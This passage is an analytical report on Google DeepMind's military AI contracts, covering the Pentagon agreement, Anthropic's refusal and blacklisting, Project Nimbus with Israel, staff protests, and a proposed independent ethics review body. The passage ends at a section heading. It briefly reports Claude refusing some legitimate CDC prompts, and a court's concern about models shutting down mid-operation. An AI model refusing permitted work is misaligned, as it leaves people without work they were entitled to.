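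One partial remedy is a contract that allows auditors with security clearances to inspect how the military uses the model. Another is for the supplier to train the model to refuse certain tasks, which works without any connection to the company because the refusals are part of the model. The duty to adjust filters weakens this second remedy. Government customers can have good reasons to want such changes. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But Google has apparently accepted the duty in general terms. The reports mention only settings and filters, so Google may have kept control over what it trains into Gemini itself.

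### What employees asked for

The first organised protest came in late February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept all lawful uses and Google was negotiating its own terms. Turner wrote a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google Research within a day or two. The signatories asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

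Many of them also opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere in the world. To improve the request's chances, they left this out, a decision Turner now regrets. The petition therefore asked for no more protection for people in Britain than Google's statement about "domestic" surveillance gives them.

In March, Dean and other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. According to press reports that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials took the brief as a sign that Google might withdraw from a deal under pressure from its staff, as it had from Project Maven. This is the best evidence that the protests affected the negotiations, though at most they delayed an agreement.

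More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, then signed a letter to Sundar Pichai. They asked him to refuse all classified work but did not ask Google to end its unclassified work for the military. The Washington Examiner dates the letter to 27 April, the day Google signed, so the letter can hardly have influenced the terms. Turner signed the letter despite thinking that a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong place to draw the line, though better than no line.

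Google never announced the agreement internally, according to Turner, who learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight. A researcher told Fortune it felt as if the company had made the deal "in the dark", and hoped staff could use what little leverage they had to win a commitment to more transparency. The researcher thought pushing back had become harder since 2018 because automation was reducing headcounts across the industry.

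Turner resigned over the agreement. So did René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security at Google, who said that management had lost its moral compass and that leaving had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner knew of no one else who had left for this reason, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that by late October the BBC had found other staff who had left or were preparing to. The known resignations are still few. Turner also had a narrower aim than the CWU, seeking binding limits on autonomous targeting and on the profiling of people while leaving room for other military work.

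### Anthropic's refusal and its consequences

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under rules that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services.

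Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Anthropic wrote that its "strong preference" was to continue serving the military with the two safeguards in place, and it offered to help with the move to another supplier if the Pentagon preferred that.

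On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

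Courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Lin struck down one of them, along with the wider bans, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That designation rested on a broader law, and the majority held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the legal definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

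Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

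How much the refusal cost Anthropic is unclear. The company told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and told staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had risen to second place in the App Store. Judges cited both remarks in an April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced. Anthropic had reason to stress its losses in court and to reassure customers elsewhere, so the actual loss probably falls between the two accounts. The government also kept working with Anthropic. Around April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying its newer model, Mythos.

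Google could easily do without the Pentagon's $200 million, which is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Retaliation is the bigger danger, because Google sells to many government agencies and has been fighting Justice Department antitrust cases. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic's petition for a rehearing likewise argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

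That danger may be greater for a company that sells with conditions than for one that stops selling. The majority was concerned that a supplier whose model was already part of military systems could limit what the model did. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a similar argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses, but accepted that a company may decline the government's business. On that view, the CWU's demand is more legitimate than Anthropic's position was. Withdrawal would still carry some risk, because Hegseth also threatened to compel supply.

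### Google's case for the agreement

*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the agreement to staff the day after the company signed it. Google argues publicly that offering its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" is a responsible way to support national security. Few people find the uses it lists, such as logistics and cybersecurity, objectionable in themselves.

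On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Nolan lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among those that accepted similar terms. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on any one, Tom's Hardware reported. If Google left, the others could do most of the work.

Hassabis's broader argument about threats to democratic values applies here too, since democracies that hold back may lose the ability to deter authoritarian states that don't. Better AI might also make a war less terrible, for instance by helping an analyst notice that a proposed target is a school. Commanders need to know that a tool will work, and the majority in the Anthropic case took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down during an operation.

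These are good reasons for democratic armies to have AI, but weaker reasons for Google to supply it without enforceable limits. The US military evidently valued Claude even with Anthropic's two restrictions. The Pentagon used Claude under those restrictions, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, and did not treat them as a security risk until the negotiations broke down. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

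The appeal to industry-standard terms is not very persuasive either. The terms are standard largely because Hegseth ordered officials to demand them and then punished the company that refused. If the comparison is accurate, Google also accepted less control over its safety mechanisms than OpenAI, a direct competitor, did.

Hassabis says that Google only takes on work when the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that Google cannot weigh uses it doesn't know about. The company can still estimate the benefits and harms of military access in general, as it would for any general-purpose product, but it cannot apply the test to a particular operation. This limitation is serious because a single use could involve choosing whom to kill.

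The argument that others would replace Google is stronger. If Google alone withdrew, the Pentagon would probably be inconvenienced but not lose much. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models regardless, but thinks Google might have formed a coalition with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown some independence earlier. OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, so that chance was largely gone by the time the unions wrote their letter.

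### The agreement since May

Military use of Gemini has grown a great deal. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users by mid-June, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). That is equivalent to about half of the Pentagon's military and civilian personnel. The portal handles unclassified work, so much of this use is presumably for routine office tasks.

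On 31 August the Pentagon announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Gemini on the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Far more people would notice if Google withdrew now than if it had done so in December 2025, but they would also have alternatives. Staff and the public would find it much harder to detect a change to the terms for classified work, because those terms were already secret.

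### A complete end or narrower limits

The table compares several alternatives to the present agreement, including the CWU's demand. The last two columns are inferences from the reported terms.

| Policy | Who has asked for it | What the US military could still use | Whether Google could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military use | The CWU | Nothing from Google | Largely, though contractors might still use Gemini on the military's behalf |
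| No classified work | The letter to Pichai | Gemini for unclassified work | Yes, since Google knows which networks it supplies |
| Binding limits on weapons and surveillance | Turner, and Anthropic in its own negotiations | Gemini for everything outside the limits | Only with audits or honest reports from the Pentagon |
| The present agreement | Google and the Pentagon | Gemini for any lawful purpose | Probably not on classified networks |

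The best argument for a complete end to military use is that people can verify it. Journalists and employees can usually find out whether Google has a military contract, but not what an officer asked Gemini on a secret network. The Pentagon can also switch a general model from paperwork to planning an attack without buying anything new. Someone who thinks the US military is fighting an unjust war in Iran has a further reason to want a complete end, because logistics and maintenance also help sustain the war.

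The demand goes much too far for those whose objection is to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It would take Gemini away from people who use it to defend networks against hackers or to draft routine documents. It also has less documented support among staff than the narrower requests. The petition to Dean, the letter to Pichai and Gizmodo's summary of UTAW's list all omit it.

The letter to Pichai offers a better compromise. Refusing classified work would keep Google out of the setting where it has the least chance of learning about abuses, while preserving many of the uses it cites in its own defence. Google would have to give up some valuable secret work, such as missile defence. It would also need better terms for unclassified work, because it had reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses there too before it signed the April amendment.

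Binding limits with independent audits would be better still, because they would allow the useful classified work to continue. Hegseth's January order makes them hard to obtain, but perhaps not impossible. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei sent him revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Google has more to offer the Pentagon and eight years' experience of staff revolts, so it could at least have tried for such terms. If the Pentagon rejects any enforceable limit, the case for the CWU's demand becomes much stronger, because Google would then have to either supply AI without limits or not supply it at all.

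## Ending use by the Israeli military

The CWU also wants Israel to stop using Google's AI. The main contract at issue is Project Nimbus, which dates from 2021 and reportedly bars Google from restricting how the Israeli government uses the company's products. Journalists have established that the Israeli military sought Google's AI during the war in Gaza and that Google's staff helped it. They have not established what the military did with the technology.

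### What Project Nimbus supplies

Google and Amazon share the $1.2 billion contract. They built data centres in Israel and sell storage, computing power and software to the country's public bodies. Google's part includes videoconferencing and AI that detects objects in images and video, according to The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that training materials leaked in 2022 also covered face detection and "sentiment analysis".

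The Israeli government planned from the start for its military to use Nimbus. In 2021 the Finance Ministry announced that the project would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others", according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). Google expected the Defense Ministry to be its largest Nimbus customer. Internal forecasts reviewed by The New York Times show that Google expected the ministry to pay $525 million between 2021 and 2028, and the rest of central government $208 million. The ministry's share was about 42% of the $1.26 billion Google expected in all, which included sales to local governments and healthcare providers. Google made these forecasts before the war, and its actual sales may have been quite different.

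The contract also covers two state-owned arms manufacturers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries. They do not have to buy cloud services, but any they do buy must come from Google or Amazon unless two government committees grant an exemption. This rule alone does not show that Google supplies either firm, and Rafael announced in 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon. However, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) reports that Google sells cloud services to Israel Aerospace Industries through Nimbus.

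### Google's power to restrict or suspend service

Google says that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus have agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Its standard terms prohibit uses that can cause death or serious injury. But "adjusted" terms apply instead, according to an Israeli government overview of the contract quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). The Finance Ministry keeps those terms confidential. According to the same overview, the government "may make any use of any service included in the supplier's catalog".

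In January 2021, before Google signed the contract, its staff warned in an internal report that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. Google also could not limit the kinds of information that the Defense Ministry or the Israeli Security Agency moved to the cloud, according to The Intercept.

Sources conflict on whether Google can suspend a customer that breaks its rules. The New York Times reported that Israel had granted Google this right during negotiations. A later investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian found that Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if Israel breaches their terms of service. The later account is probably more reliable because its reporters had a finalised version of the contract.

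The two accounts may be compatible. According to a second internal report obtained by The Intercept, any conflict between Google's terms and the Israeli government's requirements would be resolved in the customer's favour. A right to suspend service would then be of little use. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer in 2021 whether the company could ever end its service to the government, the lawyer replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no".

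Microsoft apparently had more freedom than Google. In 2025 it investigated a Guardian report that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. It then cut off a Defense Ministry unit from some services under its standard terms. If the reports about Nimbus are right, Google could not do the same without breaching its contract.

Foreign courts and police would also struggle to learn what Israel does on Google's servers. Google must notify Israel of foreign demands for Israel's data and resist them. Breese reports that Google and Amazon also agreed to use a secret code to tip off the Israeli government if law enforcement anywhere ordered them to hand over its data.

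These terms make the demand harder to meet than a demand to leave a Pentagon programme. Google ended its work on Maven by letting the contract run out, but Israel can extend Nimbus for up to 23 years. According to Google's second internal report, the company had "limited ability" to withdraw. Leaving early would probably mean a legal dispute in Israel, since the contract is under exclusive Israeli jurisdiction.

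### Evidence of military use

In April 2024, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* reported that the ministry had its own "landing zone" in Google Cloud, a secure entry point through which it could store data and use AI services. Under a draft contract dated 27 March 2024, Google would charge the ministry more than $1 million to help extend this access to more military units. TIME's copy was unsigned, but a Google employee had commented that the parties would sign it offline. TIME found no evidence that the military used Google Cloud to select targets.

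The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack* reports that in the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's Defense Ministry urgently sought more access to Vertex, a Google service that lets customers apply AI to their own data. A Google employee warned colleagues that the military would turn to Amazon if Google did not provide the access quickly, and in mid-November thanked a co-worker for helping with the request. Staff asked for more AI access for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) the following spring and summer. In November 2024, an employee requested access to Gemini for the IDF, which wanted to build an assistant to process documents and audio.

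This is good evidence that Google's cloud staff knowingly helped the military get AI during the war. But the Post could not tell from the documents how the military used it, and noted that the same tools can automate office work far from the front.

The evidence closest to combat comes from a former Google employee, who filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in August 2025. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a July 2024 support request attached to the complaint. Someone with an IDF email address wanted Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The sender had the same name as an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the whistleblower described as an IDF contractor. Google's support staff made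 suggestions and ran internal tests, and the sender later reported that the problem had resolved itself.

Google replied that it had given only standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. For a rough sense of scale, Google's video analysis service, which is separate from Gemini, costs 15 cents a minute after 1,000 free minutes, so $200 would pay for nearly 40 hours of footage a month. That would be enough to test a system but very little for an army that relies heavily on drones.

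Google's point about spending therefore suggests that large-scale use through this account is unlikely. It is a weaker answer to the allegation that Google broke its AI principles, which were still in force and had no exemption for small customers. Whether the request breached the principles depends largely on whether the customer wanted the software for targeting or only for observation.

Israeli officials have also credited commercial technology with helping the war effort. Gaby Portnoy, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in early 2024 that because of Nimbus "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting", but declined to elaborate. According to the digital rights group EFF, the commander of the army's computing unit confirmed that it used cloud storage and AI from civilian companies, in a presentation that displayed the logos of Google Cloud, Amazon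 and Microsoft. Neither official is reported to have said what Google in particular contributed, and Portnoy may have been promoting a project the government had paid for.

+972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that the Israeli military was also using facial recognition in Google Photos, a consumer product, to identify Palestinians in Gaza. The Intercept asked Google whether it allowed this, and Google would not say. Cancelling Nimbus would not prevent such use, since anyone can open a Google Photos account.

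Some staff have drawn firmer conclusions than this evidence supports. The DeepMind employee who wrote in ZNetwork said the whistleblower had "confirmed" suspicions that AI developed by Google and DeepMind staff was being used directly in Gaza. The support request is evidence that someone working with the IDF wanted Gemini to recognise soldiers from the air, but the Post reported that the complaint tied this to Gaza "without citing specific evidence". It is also unclear whether Habsora, the IDF's AI system for proposing targets, has ever run on a commercial cloud.

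The employee had some grounds for the inference. The IDF was at war in Gaza when the request arrived, and had for years been expanding its use of AI to process surveillance imagery. Given Portnoy's remark, Nimbus probably helped the Israeli war effort in some way. It is much less certain that Google's AI helped anyone choose whom to attack.

### The letter of May 2024

The first of these reports led to a protest inside DeepMind. Nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 about Google's contracts with armed forces, TIME reported that August. They wrote that it was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict" and did not name an army, but they linked to TIME's report on the Israeli Defense Ministry and to others about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. They asked DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

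- investigate allegations that armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology;
- create a governance body to prevent military use in future.

Unlike the CWU's demand, the letter's main request covered every army but only DeepMind's technology, so Israel's civilian ministries could have kept using Gemini and its army Google's storage. In effect, the signatories wanted Google to honour the terms on which it had bought DeepMind in 2014. A DeepMind employee had already told TIME in April that military work "isn't really our decision any more", because Google Cloud now sold the lab's technology.

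Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its cloud customers. Neither assurance addressed the request to cut off military users. The first covered DeepMind's own work rather than Google Cloud's sales, and the second relied on terms that Israel had apparently replaced. Eight months later, Google dropped its 2018 pledge, which was the published policy behind her first assurance.

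Three months after the letter, Google had done none of the three things, according to four people who spoke to TIME. More than 100 employees emailed managers and Google's human rights team that summer asking for a review of the company's work with the Israeli military. An employee told The Washington Post that Google ignored them. In October 2024, Kent Walker told staff again that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to its ordinary policies, according to The Intercept.

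By the following spring, some of DeepMind's London staff were turning to the CWU. *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionize and challenge deals with Israel links*, a Jerusalem Post article based on a Reuters report, mentioned their concern about reported sales to the Israeli Defense Ministry. They had reason to prefer a union to a more confrontational protest, since Google had fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus at its American offices in April 2024. Objections to Nimbus have continued. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that they contributed to the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori's resignation in October 2026.

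### Google's description of the contract

Google's standard answer, which a spokesperson gave The Intercept in 2024, is that Nimbus is not "directed at" highly sensitive or classified work, or at military workloads connected with weapons or intelligence. One signatory of the 2024 letter called this "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". "Directed at" describes the contract's purpose and does not rule out other uses by customers. The denial also does not cover military workloads that have little to do with weapons or intelligence, such as an army's payroll.

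The part about classified work is the best supported. According to internal reports The Intercept obtained, Nimbus would carry only unclassified work from the Defense Ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, and a separate contract called Natrolite would cover classified work. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked whether it was involved in Natrolite. The reports also describe a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive government information they could not share with the rest of Google and take part in joint drills. The team may exist mainly to protect the data centres from attack, but the arrangement is closer than any Google then had with another country's security establishment.

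Google's suggestion that Nimbus is mostly civilian is misleading. In early April 2024, a spokesperson gave finance, healthcare, transport and education as examples of the ministries involved, but didn't mention defence, which Google had expected to be its largest customer. By 1 May, after TIME's report about the Defense Ministry, Google had dropped the examples from its standard statement. Sundar Pichai has described Nimbus as a Finance Ministry tender, which is accurate but incomplete. KQED reported that the Israeli government's own description of the project lists the Defense Ministry and the IDF as partners.

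Google's statement is least useful as an assurance about harm, because the company cannot see much of what its customers do. This limit is reasonable, since a government should not let an American company read its citizens' health or tax records, and other cloud customers expect similar privacy. But it also means Google cannot vouch for how an army uses the same service.

In 2025 Alphabet's board also opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of Google's checks on whether customers' military use of its products contributes to human rights abuses. The board considered the existing oversight sufficient. Lawyers told The Intercept that Google's awareness of the risks could increase its legal liability, although there is almost no precedent on whether supplying software to an army makes a company complicit in that army's crimes.

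### The argument about administrative use

DeepMind's leaders have apparently given staff a stronger assurance in private. The employee who accused Google of aiding genocide said the leaders had repeatedly claimed that the work served only administrative purposes. Computer Weekly and Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties* quote the employee's reply that it was "still helping make genocide cheaper, faster and more efficient". Google has not published the assurance, so its exact wording is unknown.

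The assurance is true only if the Israeli military uses Google's AI just for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping. That is possible, but Google has limited visibility into how the military uses its AI, so it has no evident way of knowing. The request about soldiers in drone footage is also evidence against the assurance, unless that work never went beyond testing.

Even if the assurance is true, it should comfort staff only if administrative help carries little moral responsibility. Many people would accept that it carries little. Armies buy food, electricity and office software, and hardly anyone holds the electricity company responsible for an air strike. Israel could also get similar services from Amazon under the same contract, so a refusal by Google might not change much.

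The employee's argument requires that Google's tools make a real difference to the war. The claim that they make it cheaper is doubtful. Google expected about $75 million a year from the Defense Ministry, while Israel's military budget is tens of billions. Even if the tools saved the army several times what it paid for them, Israel would probably have fought just as much without the savings.

Speed is a more plausible explanation. The ministry's urgent request in October 2023 suggests it needed AI capacity quickly, which a commercial cloud can supply at once. Responsible Statecraft quotes a description of the appeal: "You pay a million dollars, you have a thousand more servers".

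The argument also depends on the war being seriously wrong, because helping an army run efficiently is not objectionable when it is defending a country lawfully. Israel says it is defending itself after an attack that killed about 1,200 people, and it denies committing genocide. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, and the Gaza Health Ministry has counted more than 71,000 Palestinian deaths. The employee's argument would be about as strong if Israel's campaign involved large-scale war crimes rather than genocide.

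Much of the disagreement is over the word "administrative", because the same tool can do clerical work and intelligence work. Fortune reported that, according to the Associated Press, the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then check against its AI targeting systems. Transcription and translation are ordinary office tasks in most organisations. The assistant that the IDF wanted to build with Gemini to process documents and audio could have done similar intelligence work, or it could have been harmless. A senior IDF official told The Washington Post that the military had tested generative AI to scan audio, video and text for an audit of its operations before the October 7 attack.

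Google's leaders may be right about how the Israeli military uses its AI, but they have not shown that they can know. The employee is probably right that administrative tools help an army fight, although nobody outside the Israeli military can say how much. Someone who accepts the employee's view of the war has good reason to want Google to stop supplying the army altogether.

The CWU's literal demand is harder to justify because it covers the whole Israeli state and would take Google's AI away from civilian bodies such as the central bank. A narrower demand would deny AI only to the military and the security services. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to assess Nimbus, recommended this restriction before Google signed, and The New York Times reported that Google had taken the same approach in other countries. Under such a rule, Google would not have to judge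 which military uses are administrative.

The contract is still an obstacle, but Google may have more choice over new models than over services it already provides. According to documents the Post obtained, Google employees had to request access to Gemini and other AI tools for the IDF, which suggests the military did not receive the newest tools automatically. If Google could have refused those requests, it could presumably refuse similar ones now.

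## An independent ethics body

Google's managers decide which armies can use Gemini, and they rarely explain their decisions to staff. The campaign wants an independent body to oversee the ethics of Google's work, but it has published almost nothing about how the body would operate. The most detailed design for one comes from Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Google never adopted his design, and Demis Hassabis doubts that such boards do the right thing under pressure.

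### What the campaign has specified

Alliance News quoted the campaign's demand for "an independent ethics oversight body". Neither the 5 May statement nor the CWU's 20 May release specifies who would appoint the body's members, which documents they could read, whether they could block a contract, or whom they would report to.

These gaps mean that very different bodies could meet the demand. If Google's leaders chose the members and could dismiss them at will, it would be hard to call the body independent. "Oversight" could mean a veto or just a right to comment. The DeepMind employees who signed the May 2024 letter seem to have wanted something close to a veto, since they asked for a governance body that would prevent military use.

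It is also unclear which company the body would oversee. The 20 May release reads as if DeepMind would create the body. But Google Cloud sells DeepMind's models to governments, so a body with authority only over DeepMind might never see a military contract.

The researcher who told Nolan about wanting a seat in the ethics review had a different idea, that employees themselves should take part in decisions. Employees understand the technology and hear about projects early, but Google controls their pay and promotion. Outsiders can object more freely but know only what the company shows them. A body could include both, but the campaign has not said whether it should.

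The organisers' aims in Steinhorn's December article are mainly about the right to refuse work and do not include an ethics body. This may only reflect what two anonymous employees chose to emphasise. Unions often leave the details of a demand for negotiation, but if this one stays vague, Google could point to a committee it already has and say it has met the demand.

### Boards that Google has already tried

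When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised an ethics board and limits on military use. Google never named the board's members. By later accounts the board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk attended, and four months later he helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. The outsiders best able to judge DeepMind's research often had AI projects of their own, and this conflict of interest seems to have been one reason the board went no further.

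DeepMind's founders also sought more independence for the lab. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, possibly like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

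A panel for DeepMind's health projects had more success. From 2016, unpaid outside reviewers examined the lab's work with British hospitals and published yearly reports that included criticisms. The panel ended after Google decided in 2018 to move the health team out of DeepMind.

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external advisory council that would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company, and another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting, and said it could not work as intended in the current environment.

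Google staff helped to end the 2019 council. Most of them objected to the choice of members, not to outside advice in general. The unions have a good reason to ask for a say in appointments, since employees are unlikely to trust a body whose members Google picks alone.

### Internal review and the drone contest

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the committees that now review its AI. A forum at DeepMind approves the release of new models, and other forums review applications before launch. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors makes recommendations on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. The campaign's complaints are mostly about who buys Google's AI, but the launch forums assess the products themselves, so a model could pass every launch review and still be sold to an army that uses it badly.

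Google does review some military projects. Early this year, its proposal advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting the proposal, Google told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records its journalists saw.

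BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports a different official reason: Google cited a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective". Both explanations could be true, and the records apparently do not prove that the review caused the withdrawal. But the order of events suggests that it did, and a company may prefer not to tell the Pentagon that it has moral objections to a project.

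If so, this is the best evidence that Google's internal process can stop a weapons project even without a published ban. Turner credits Google for it but argues that such a review can do little about the April agreement, because reviewers could see what the contest was for but cannot know how the Pentagon will use Gemini.

The episode also shows the harm secrecy can do. Staff learned of the review from the press in late April, the day after Google signed the Pentagon agreement. If Google had explained the withdrawal in February, employees would have known that the review process sometimes worked, and they could have asked why it allowed the agreement.

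Since then, Google has moved the people who do much of this work. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that a responsibility team of about 90 was to leave DeepMind in early September for the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Their concern is reasonable, because a team may find it harder to criticise a government contract from inside the organisation that manages government relations. Kent Walker was president of global affairs when he defended the Pentagon agreement to employees.

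### The two standards in Turner's framework

Turner wrote a 25-page proposal in March and later published a version that any AI company could use, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It sets standards for what government customers may do with the company's AI and proposes a review body to check contracts against them.

The first standard requires human control over the use of force. The company's AI may not form part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgment about each attack, and merely clicking "approve" does not count. A system fails the standard, even with a human nominally in charge, if it produces too many recommendations, or produces them too quickly, for anyone to evaluate properly. The rule also covers non-lethal force but exempts defences against incoming missiles.

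The second standard forbids untargeted profiling. Turner distinguishes profiling, which draws conclusions about people from data, from surveillance, which collects the data. A security agency could not feed bulk data into the AI to produce risk scores for people it had no specific reason to investigate, even if it had bought the data legally from a broker. The agency would need a judge's approval to analyze an individual in the United States, or an American citizen or permanent resident abroad. Other people abroad would get weaker protection, with exceptions for war zones.

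Turner ties the standards to how a company delivers its models, so that they can be enforced. A customer could use AI for targeting or for analysing individuals only where the supplier can monitor and suspend the system. On an isolated network, the supplier would provide only narrow models, such as translation models, after removing other capabilities as thoroughly as it could. The Pentagon agreement would almost certainly fail this test if, as Turner suspects, Gemini runs on servers with no connection to Google.

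### How the review body would work

The company's chief scientist would appoint the body's seven members. At least four would come from AI research, and one would be an expert in a field such as the law of war or human rights. The other two would come from the teams that sell to or work with governments, which at Google means Google Cloud. Turner gave Cloud these seats to reduce its opposition and to include people who know how defence contracts work. Cloud's members would have to withdraw only from reviews of their own teams' deals.

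A proposed contract would go through these steps:

1. A researcher on the body decides whether the contract might involve either standard. If it clearly does not, as with most logistics or maintenance work, the company can sign at once and the body checks the contract within 15 business days.
2. If the contract might involve a standard, the body reviews it before signature. It has ten business days from receiving complete documents and can extend this by up to ten more. If the body raises no objection in time, the company can sign.
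3. If the body finds that the contract breaks a standard, only the chief scientist or the chief executive can approve it anyway, and they must give the body a written explanation.
4. The body counts each of these overrides in a yearly report to all AI staff, which also records whether it still disagreed after reading the explanation.

Turner says delays are capped at 10 days, but with the extension a review could take about four weeks, which is still short compared with a contract that may last years.

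Two or three members would hold security clearances so that they could examine classified contracts and give the others an unclassified summary. Members would spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews, supported by at least four staff. The body could not veto contracts. It would have the final say only on changes to the tools that let the company monitor and suspend customers.

Staff assigned to a government deployment would have the right to ask whether the body had approved it. If leaders had overridden an adverse finding, staff could refuse to keep working on the deployment, and managers could not hold the refusal against them in a performance review.

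Turner also appealed to executives' self-interest. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, an American contractor, over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. No court has held an AI company liable in a similar way, but Turner argued that a record of careful reviews would help Google defend itself in such a case.

### What happened to the proposal at Google

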